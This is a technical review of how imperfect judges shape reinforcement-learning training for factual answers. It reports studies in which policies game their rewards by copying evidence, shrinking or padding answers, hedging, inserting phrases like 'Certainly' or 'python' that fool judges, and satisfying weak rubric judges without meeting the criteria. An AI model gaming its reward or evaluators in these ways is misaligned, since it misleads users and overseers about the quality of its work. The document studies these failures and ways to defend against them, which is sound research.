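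The share of claims counted as supported also depends on the sources used to check them. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, that share fell by about twenty percentage points for models that wrote at length.

Judges also misapply the labels. In that study, two authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A strict default therefore penalises some claims because the judge overlooked their support, as well as claims that had none.

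A judge that penalises only contradictions depends on a different label, which may be no more reliable. A human annotator checked 99 verdicts from the *LLMpedia* judge. The judge had labelled 33 claims as contradicted, but the annotator found only 24 in the whole sample, so at least nine of the 33 labels were wrong by the annotator's standard.

A system can also delay the default verdict. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which one model investigates a collection of documents and another checks its findings against the same sources. If a finding fails the check, the investigator receives the checker's comments and tries again. This resembles the German judge's warning about how a case will end without more evidence. The approach suits a policy that can search, but each extra round adds to the compute needed for training.

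### Rewarding answers that contain no contradiction

Binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR, gives an answer 1 point if the judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The judge is told to give the full point even if the answer includes information that the documents don't mention. "I don't know" also gets 1 point, because it contradicts nothing. The ten-claim answer would score 0 because of its one contradicted claim, and 1 without that claim.

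Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used this reward to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real questions from chatbot users. They collected up to ten web pages for each question in advance and discarded questions with fewer than three. Discarding these questions matters because a judge with a lenient default accepts everything when it has no evidence. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then compared each answer with the eight most relevant excerpts.

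Chen and colleagues give two main reasons for scoring the whole answer at once. The judge reads the documents once instead of once per claim, which made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. Scoring the whole answer also gives no partial credit, so the policy can't make up for a false statement by adding true ones. When they instead rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements, and the quality of its answers fell. A 0-to-10 rating from the same judge also failed, because the policy learned the styles that the judge rated highly.

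The table compares Binary RAR with a reward based on VeriScore, both applied to Qwen3-8B.

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in long answers that lack support | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Short answers that are wrong | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Quality of chat answers (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of skill and knowledge | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

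The test of long answers counts unsupported claims as errors, whereas the training does not. Binary RAR still did slightly better on the test than the reward that penalised such claims directly. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number with support barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the policy dropped were unsupported. The documents probably contradicted enough of its guesses that guessing lowered its reward on average, even though many individual guesses went unpunished.

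On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was about the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so training had not erased its factual knowledge.

These results don't isolate the effect of the default verdict, because the VeriScore reward also differs in scoring claims one at a time and in giving partial credit. Both policies and the judge come from the same model family. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of its skills, which may account for some of the skills it kept.

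Under binary RAR, an empty answer scores 1 because it contains no contradiction, so adding a claim can never raise the expected reward. The policy keeps giving information only because a separate term, the KL penalty, discourages it from moving away from the original model's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues set this penalty too low, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

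Long answers can also leave the policy with no training signal. Suppose an answer makes thirty independent claims, each with a 90% chance of escaping contradiction. About 4% of such answers would score a point, so in about 70% of groups of eight, all eight answers would score 0.

### Answers that shrink

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also scored the whole answer at once, but with the strict default. An answer earned 1 point if the evidence supported every factual sentence and 0 if any sentence was unsupported or contradicted. To measure what this reward left out, they gave each question a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. The table shows the results of training two models with this reward, with the checklist alone and with a combination of the two.

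| Model and reward | Answers with full support | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Strict support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combination | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Strict support | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
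| Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Combination | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Under the strict reward, the DeepSeek model dropped more than half of its factual sentences and covered less than half as much of the checklist as before. It cut errors, but also material that the questions called for. In early runs, its answers shortened sharply within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Strict training also hurt performance on tasks where facts matter less. Qwen's win rate against a fixed competitor in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

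The combined reward gives 0.5 for full support, up to 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Training with it improved support and coverage on both models, although support rose much less than with the strict reward.

Its weights imply odd thresholds for when a doubtful point is worth adding. Required points make up 80% of the coverage score, so if a question has five of them, covering one more adds 0.4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.064 to the reward. Adding an unsupported sentence to an otherwise fully supported answer loses 0.5, so a doubtful point is worth adding there only if the judge is more than 87% likely to find support for it. But if another sentence already lacks support, the 0.5 is lost anyway and the threshold drops to zero. Before training, nearly four in five answers had an unsupported sentence, which may be one reason the Qwen model wrote more factual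 sentences after training. Penalizing each unsupported sentence separately would keep the threshold from dropping to zero.

The best-established result in this area is that training makes answers shorter. This has appeared in several model families, with different judges, on both text and images. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports it for a model based on Qwen3-VL-32B that writes long image captions. The judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10 for accuracy and coverage, with instructions to treat false claims as worse than omissions. The captions became much shorter and contained fewer false claims, but they also left out more of what the pictures showed.

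Binary RAR produced short answers even with a lenient default when the KL penalty was weak, so a strict default is not the only cause. These rewards all penalize false claims more reliably than omissions.

*ClaimDiff-RL* proposes having the judge compare each caption with a reference caption, check every difference against the image, and count omissions as errors alongside false claims. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral score, so it can't earn full marks by being too vague to dispute. The designers can choose how heavily to weigh severe errors, such as invented objects, relative to minor ones.

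| Weights for minor, moderate and severe errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Moving from the first row to the second removes about 2.1 false claims for each extra omission, and moving from the second to the third removes about 1.75. The second move is therefore worthwhile only if an omission is less than about 1.75 times as bad as a false claim. The formula for the threshold uses the same ratio, but here it is measured on what a policy learned to write.

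These figures come from one policy, and the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged its answers in both training and testing. Human experts agreed with 87% of Gemini's labels in an audit. A second model's counts of false claims correlated moderately with Gemini's (0.54), and its counts of missing facts correlated less (0.33). A reward for coverage depends on judging missing facts, which seems to be harder than judging false claims.

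### Copying instead of writing

A policy that can read the judge's evidence can meet a strict standard of proof by repeating that evidence. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from a few retrieved passages. Their basic reward was the share of sentences that a checking model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, classified as supported. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that also appeared in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

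Copied sentences are almost always supported. In human labels of one set of model answers, 12.2% of authored sentences lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, and the judge accepts a share s_c of copied sentences and s_a of authored ones, the reward is

s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a).

At the human rates, copying every sentence instead of none would raise the reward from about 0.88 to 0.98, without making the policy's own sentences any more accurate.

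The table shows what Qwen3.5-9B learned, measured on the ASQA question set. The last column shows how often the expected short answers appeared in the response.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Share of supported sentences | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
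| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the basic reward, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, most of them copied, and lost much of their useful content, even though the reward rose almost to its maximum. A KL penalty stopped the extra copying but more than doubled the refusals. The penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then declined nearly two thirds of the questions and wrote many more empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

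Pham and colleagues propose giving credit only to sentences that the policy wrote itself, that the passages support, and that say more than the question already implies. To test the last condition, the checker assesses the sentence with only the question as evidence, and the sentence gets no credit if the checker accepts it.

They also change how the update uses the scores. Standard GRPO strengthens or weakens all the sentences in an answer together. In samples from untrained models, it would have strengthened 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the authored, supported ones, counting only sentences whose probability it would have changed, so it barely distinguished between the two kinds. The new method compares each sentence with all the others in the group of attempts and strengthens only those with above-average credit.

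Like Binary RAR, this stops true sentences from diluting a false one, but the policy keeps the credit for its good sentences.

Pham and colleagues tested their method on four models and five sets of questions. The share of authored sentences without support fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. Copying, refusals and empty sentences fell in every combination of model and question set. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good as the original models' answers. Human annotators checked one model on one set of questions and found that 24.8% of its sentences lacked support, down from 33.2%.

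The sentence-by-sentence comparison seems to matter, not just the three tests. When Pham and colleagues kept the tests but went back to updating whole answers together, Qwen3.5-9B's error rate rose on four of the five question sets.

There is good evidence for the incentive to copy, because the gap between copied and authored sentences appeared in all four models, under several checkers and in human labels. The fall to 14 words was found in one model on one set of questions. The repair worked more broadly, but every method used the same checker as its reward, and most of the competing methods were trained only once.

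The repair has two drawbacks. It gives no credit for declining, so the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer. It also discourages copying, which is sometimes useful. A reader who asks for the maximum dose of simvastatin is probably best served by the exact words of the prescribing information. A judge for medical answers might therefore give full credit for relevant text in quotation marks, and apply the authorship test only to the explanation around it.

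### True claims that nobody asked for

A policy can also raise its share of supported claims by adding true statements that don't address the question. The main term of one published reward, FactGRPO, is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. The ten-claim answer scores 6/11, or 0.55, on this term. If the policy adds five well-known but irrelevant facts about the history of statins, the score rises to 11/16, or 0.69, even though the error remains.

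Amatya and colleagues retrained a Llama model with FactGRPO and four other published methods. They found that FactGRPO's reward rises with the amount of filler in a biography, and that 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained filler. That was the lowest rate among the methods that produced long answers, and the highest was 46%, so these figures don't show that the policy learned to pad. However, the run used about a tenth of the original amount of training, and a longer one might have led to more padding.

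Chen and colleagues have more direct evidence from the experiment where rewarding the share of uncontradicted claims produced less relevant answers. They also saw the VeriScore-trained model shift to general statements that were trivially true. Both observations come from one family of models and rest on examples and overall quality scores, not a count of irrelevant claims.

The obvious fix is a relevance check that removes filler before the judge calculates the score. Amatya and colleagues did not train a model with such a check, but when they applied one to finished answers, the share of supported claims fell for every method that produced long answers, by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general requests.

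Training with their filter could teach a policy to leave out useful material. In the human audit, 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but so were 45% of those it removed. FactGRPO already includes a term for relevance, but the term for supported claims outweighs it, and training with the relevance term gave similar results to training without it. A checklist like Wang and colleagues' avoids part of the problem, because filler doesn't cover any of the listed points.

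The reproduction is also a reason for caution about published gains in general. None of the five methods produced a substantial improvement when tested on the same tasks with the same starting model. One had the highest share of supported claims on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but it averaged only 0.6 claims per biography. Amatya and colleagues used smaller training budgets than the original papers and trained each method once, so some of the methods may work better than these results suggest.

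### Hedging

A policy can weaken a doubtful claim instead of dropping it. "Muscle pain may start within the first week" is much harder to contradict than the same sentence without "may", so a judge that penalises only contradictions will rarely penalise it.

*ClaimDiff-RL* uses two defences. The judge's instructions treat a hedge as an error when the image clearly shows the answer, as when a caption calls a plainly red awning "possibly red". A separate penalty multiplies the reward by

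exp(−c × excess),

where the excess is the number of hedging phrases beyond a free allowance that grows with the length of the caption, and c sets how severe the penalty is. If c were 0.1, three excess phrases would cut the reward by about 26%.

Adding the penalty and allowance reduced the trained model's hedging phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words, or from about four to two in a 250-word caption. Accuracy hardly changed, as false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The model could evidently drop the hedges from most of the statements it had hedged without making more mistakes.

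This is the narrowest of the four findings, since it concerns one captioning model and one judge. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show how much of the hedging came from training.

The penalty on hedging words may not carry over directly from captions to written answers. The judge of a caption can usually check it against the image, so a hedge there often conceals something the policy could have stated. But when the evidence doesn't address muscle pain, "may" accurately describes what anyone can conclude about it. A penalty that counts hedging words treats both cases the same, and beyond the free allowance it would push the policy towards flat assertions that nobody can check.

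The instruction to the judge is easier to adapt, because it depends on the evidence. A judge of medical answers could reject "these drugs may interact" when the prescribing information forbids the combination. It could accept the hedged sentence about muscle pain and reject the unhedged version until the policy finds a source. Training would then reward the policy for stating well-supported claims plainly, while still letting it mention a useful possibility as uncertain. This version would need its own training experiment, because both of the captioning model's defences relied on an image that settled most questions.

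## Training with a judge that makes mistakes

With a judge that never makes mistakes, a 1-point penalty for rejected answers sets the assertion threshold at 50%, so asserting a claim raises a policy's expected reward only when the policy is more than 50% confident in it. Real judges make many mistakes, which shift this threshold, and some of these mistakes let the policy earn reward without being right.

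### How errors move the assertion threshold

The earlier formula for an imperfect judge assumes that its errors depend only on whether a claim is true. With t as the threshold that the payoffs would set under a perfect judge, and f as the share of false claims that the actual judge accepts, asserting a claim with confidence q pays when

q > (t − f) / J.

The table applies this formula to two of the judges audited earlier. The model judge from MATH-500 accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of right ones, while the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepts 2.0% of wrong answers and rejects 39.2% of right ones. The thresholds are calculated from these error rates and have not been measured in a training experiment.

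| Penalty for a rejected answer | Threshold with a perfect judge | With the lenient model judge | With the strict reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 25% | Always pays to answer | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 3 | 75% | 82% | Never pays to answer |
| 9 | 90% | Never pays to answer | Never pays to answer |

With a 1-point penalty, the lenient judge would train a policy to give answers that have only a one-in-three chance of being right, while the strict judge would train it to withhold answers that have a four-in-five chance of being right.

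Even a lenient judge can raise the threshold. This one raises it from 75% to 82% because it still rejects about one right answer in six, and each rejection carries a 3-point penalty. With a 9-point penalty, a policy does better to abstain with either judge, even when it is certain of its answer.

As before, designers who know the error rates can correct for them by changing the penalty. A 90% threshold for drug doses needs a penalty of about 3.7 points with the lenient judge and 1.2 with the strict one, instead of 9. But the correction can go out of date. If the policy's mistakes became more plausible and the lenient judge came to accept 60% of them, the 3.7-point penalty would lower the threshold to 79%.

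The assumption about errors is also strong. In the audits, some judges rejected right answers mainly on hard questions. Other things being equal, this raises the threshold for those questions, and the policy learns to abstain on them.

### Random errors

J also determines whether training improves a policy at all. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed this mathematically for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge's errors are random.

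Suppose a share p of the policy's attempts at a question are wrong. After GRPO subtracts the average score and divides by the spread σ, right attempts score higher than wrong ones by J/σ on average. In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong attempts then changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive. If J is above zero, the share of wrong attempts falls, and if J is below zero, it rises until nearly every attempt is wrong. At zero there is no systematic change. The squared terms make learning very slow when almost all attempts are wrong or almost all are right.

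Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. There are two exceptions. A policy that never produces a right answer cannot learn to produce one. And under a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its original behaviour, the share of wrong attempts settles at a level that depends on J and is higher with a worse judge.

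To test the prediction, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They took the correct verdicts from unit tests and flipped some at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. The table gives the average of five runs for each condition.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
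| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction. The runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so they don't show whether training with the noisy judges would eventually have matched training with the perfect one.

### Whether false acceptance costs more

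Two of the judges in the table have a J of 0.3, but the one whose only errors were false rejections produced the better policy. Rad and colleagues take this as a sign that false acceptances are especially dangerous.

The paper's own formula suggests that false acceptances may have done more harm in this experiment because the problems were hard. When 12.8% of attempts are right, the judge with only false rejections accepts about 4% of attempts, and the judge with only false acceptances accepts about 74%. Because the first judge accepts so few, its spread σ is small and its gap J/σ is about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the second. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, because most of the first judge's groups contain no acceptance and provide no training signal. Once more than half of the attempts are right, the second judge has the larger gap.

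In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses from random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and, in their main experiment, reversed every test result for some groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's score on the correct tests late in training was within 1 percentage point of its score after training without errors. The loss was about 2 points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially from 40%. The real losses could be larger, because there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

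Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error because it only reverses that group's update. If it happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Errors that affect attempts separately can change which attempts look better than others. The best score without errors was 0.900. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.891 when the errors hit whole groups, 0.864 when they hit whole attempts and 0.854 when they hit single tests. The policy also lost a quarter of a point whenever it produced no code block, and the researchers added no errors to that penalty, so some of the improvement under noisy rewards may be in formatting.

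Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the policy's score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision, meaning a smaller share of what it accepted was correct.

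In the revised version of the study, the researchers warn against inferring that designers should favour precision, though Gupta and Joshi's survey cites the study for that advice. A judge's precision depends on how many of the policy's answers are right, so it can fall because the policy has got worse. Each judge also graded only the answers of the policy it was training, and the researchers never compared the two judges on the same answers.

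Nor does their experiment with unequal error rates settle the question. It made one random decision for each group about whether to reject all its correct results, and another about whether to accept all its incorrect ones. If a and b are the probabilities of those two errors, then, leaving aside the formatting penalty, the update is

- correct with probability (1 − a)(1 − b),
- reversed with probability ab,
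- zero the rest of the time, because every attempt gets the same score.

Swapping a and b changes none of these, so a judge with 30% false rejections and no false acceptances gives the same training signal as one with the rates reversed. This experiment therefore could not have detected a difference between the effects of the two errors.

### Errors that a policy can reproduce

If the judge's error depends on something in the answer, such as an official-looking link, the error happens again whenever the policy repeats that feature, so the policy can learn to keep using it. The policy can't learn a habit from random errors, because repeating the same answer doesn't make them happen again.

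*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge error in training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers started with verdicts from an exact checker and added one flaw at a time. The table shows how often the policy's first answer was right after training.

| Flaw in the judge | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
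| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right number | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

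Qwen lost about 3 points when the judge accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but about 21 or 85 points, depending on the word, when the judge accepted a single word.

The two words tend to appear with different kinds of answers. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct working. Every answer then earned full marks, so the policy stopped improving. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output, and the update made the policy worse at doing the sum.

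Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They score a batch of attempts with the exact checker, subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the spread, then average the results over the attempts that contain the pattern. A positive figure means attempts with the pattern are better on average than the rest.

They repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. Training collapsed when a phrase was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. If a phrase was both rare and associated with wrong answers, learning to do the sums eliminated it before the policy could exploit it.

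The original policy therefore matters as much as the judge. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw did not harm it. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for real programming tests that missed some bad code. Those tests raised the training reward without lowering accuracy on other problems, and the wrong answers they let through did not become more common over 800 training steps.

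For the same reason, an error rate measured before training can be misleading. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the judge always accepts. The phrase adds only 0.1 percentage points to the false acceptance rate at first, but if training spreads it to every answer, the judge accepts everything and J is zero. In the arithmetic experiment with approximate answers, the false acceptance rate was close to 100% by about the 50th step.

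False rejections that a policy can learn to avoid did much less harm. In an extreme case, the judge rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fill its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector, and both then got better at arithmetic. However, training was slower, and each model learned an unwanted habit.

False rejections are probably not as harmless for policies that can abstain. In these experiments, "I don't know" scored no better than a wrong answer, so a policy had no reason to stop trying even when many of its correct answers were rejected. If rejected answers lost a point and abstentions didn't, the strict reward model's 39.2% false rejection rate would make abstaining the better choice whenever the policy was less than 82% confident.

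### Answers that fool AI judges

Researchers planted the flaws in the arithmetic experiment, but policies also learn to exploit flaws in AI judges that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve answers that began with a stock phrase announcing reasoning. About 94% of the policy's outputs became that phrase with no reasoning after it. In another study, five of ten mathematics runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers, and the habit was established within about 170 steps.

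A judge probably accepts such answers because it looks for errors and finds none. An empty answer makes no false claim, so it would also earn full marks under Binary RAR. Requiring an answer to make a checkable claim before the judge considers it, in effect a burden of production, would exclude the crudest cases.

Training the judge on examples of tricks helps it resist those tricks. In the study with the empty answers, researchers fine-tuned the judge on short texts that had fooled it. The average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen across two sets of problems recurred. But a new search found other texts that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Larger judges are not reliably harder to fool either.

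### Rubrics and criteria the answer doesn't meet

For open-ended questions, designers often give the judge a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models from different companies, which was not used in training. Before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria were false acceptances by the panel's standard, and 6.8% were false rejections. The strong judge's figures were 4.8% and 3.2%.

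Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the policy appeared to be learning mostly how to satisfy the weak judge without meeting the criteria. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

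The two policies diverged in the same way on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

The judge's mistakes were ordinary reading errors. In about a third of them, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only one. For example, a criterion might require an answer to say both that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin and that the patient should stop simvastatin during the antibiotic course. A judge that gives credit for mentioning only the interaction teaches the policy to leave out the advice. In other cases the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The strong judge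 made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often. Splitting each double requirement into two criteria would probably remove many of these errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They let the policy see the rubric while it wrote an answer, then calculated how probable the same answer would have been without the rubric. This probability rose and fell with the panel's score, and in every run the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop training.

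Training with a strong judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. The panel of three models preferred the trained medical policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric. It rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to errors or other content it should avoid. As training went on, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This pattern is consistent with the earlier experiment that rewarded only checklist coverage, but it doesn't prove that the weighting caused the decline, and the researchers trained each policy only once. A judge can apply a high standard of proof to every criterion and still reward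 false claims if no criterion covers them.

### Learning only from rejections

Many judges are far more reliable when they reject than when they accept. A program that fails a correct test has a fault, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, November 2026) therefore presents a method that learns nothing directly from acceptances. Xu, He and colleagues first measured this difference in reliability for several judges. On three sets of programming problems, every answer that the public tests rejected was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of those they accepted. When a model checked its own olympiad mathematics, about 96% of its rejections were correct, but 45% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

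Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less probable and leaves accepted ones alone. Two features keep it from pushing too hard. The first compares the policy with the original model. Let Δ be the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives a rejected answer, minus the same figure for the original model. The strength of the push is

2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where β is a setting that controls how sharply the strength changes. It is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and approaches zero as the rejected answer becomes much rarer than it was in the original model.

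The second feature multiplies the push by the share of the group's attempts that the judge accepted. If the judge accepted 4 of 16, the update pushes down the other 12 at a quarter of full strength. If it accepted none, the group has no effect, because making 16 failures less likely doesn't indicate what should replace them.

The results depend on how many attempts the policy gets. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B got at least one attempt right on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

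| | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO concentrates the policy on answers that already pass, which suits someone who asks a question once. NOPO keeps a wider range of answers, so it does better when something else can pick out the right one later. On a second set of programming problems, NOPO's single-attempt accuracy was slightly below the original model's. NOPO is therefore a poor choice for a chatbot that gives one answer, but promising for a system that generates many candidate programs and tests them.

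NOPO also depends on the judge catching errors. The public tests caught more than 80% of wrong programs, but the self-checking mathematics judge caught about 10% of wrong answers. With that judge, NOPO beat GRPO by less than 1 point on one model and did slightly worse on the other.

In the simvastatin answer, this approach would make the twelve-hour claim less probable, because the prescribing information contradicts it, and leave the unsupported claim about muscle pain alone. It also gives no direct reward to a trick that fools the judge. But making rejected answers less probable makes all the others relatively more probable, including empty answers and tricks the judge never rejects. Training on prose would probably need a separate reward for useful content to prevent this.

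### When a stricter standard helps

The earlier formulas describe how a stricter standard works when the judge's errors are random. It reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections, and it speeds up learning if J/σ rises as a result. But the policy may be able to reproduce an error with a trick. If the judge accepts the trick at a rate g and honest attempts at a rate h, training favours the trick whenever g is greater than h. Raising the standard then helps only if it brings g below h.

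In the arithmetic experiments, cutting the judge's tolerance from 100% to 10% raised accuracy by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo. Near misses were still easier to produce than exact answers, and the judge still gave them full marks. With an instruction-tuned model that was already good at producing near misses, training collapsed at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, and even there it only plateaued.

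A stricter judge can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues started with a judge that accepted wrong answers within a range around the right number, then made it reject the half of that range on one side. Training with the stricter judge produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, probably because it trained them to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

Making the trick unreliable worked better. When the judge accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as under the exact checker. Once a policy gets more than half of the sums right, solving them earns more reward than a trick that works half the time.

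Requiring several reviews to agree can also make a trick unreliable, but only if the reviews fail independently. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on proofs from mathematics textbooks, rewarding a proof only if an AI judge found it correct in all eight reviews. The model's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5%, so a strict standard need not prevent learning when about half of the attempts are good to begin with. But the paper's main comparisons are between ways of consulting the textbook, so they don't show how much the strict rule contributed.

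Suppose each review accepts a correct proof 98% of the time and a flawed proof that uses a certain trick 90% of the time. Requiring eight reviews to all accept widens this gap if they make their mistakes independently, since correct proofs then pass 85% of the time and the trick only 43%. But eight reviews by the same model may all miss the same flaw, and the stricter rule can then make cheating the better option. If the trick fools either all eight reviews or none, it still passes 90% of the time, while correct proofs pass only 85% of the time if the reviews wrongly reject them independently.

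A larger penalty for rejection has little effect on a trick that the judge almost always accepts. It mainly discourages honest answers, which the judge sometimes rejects.

A judge is harder to fool if it requires evidence that the policy can't produce by changing its wording. If the judge only counts citations, raising the requirement from one to three can be met by inventing two more. If the judge opens the cited pages, invented citations fail however many there are, although the policy may then learn to exploit weaknesses in how the judge reads those pages.

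Even occasional access to better evidence can help. Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on one step in ten and the flawed judge on the rest. This turned most plateaus into delays, because once the flawed judge accepted every answer, only the exact checker's verdicts affected the policy. Preventing the "python" collapse required an exact check on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct working.

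Medical and historical claims have no exact checker. The nearest equivalent is probably careful human review of a sample of answers, but it is uncertain how well that would work during training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

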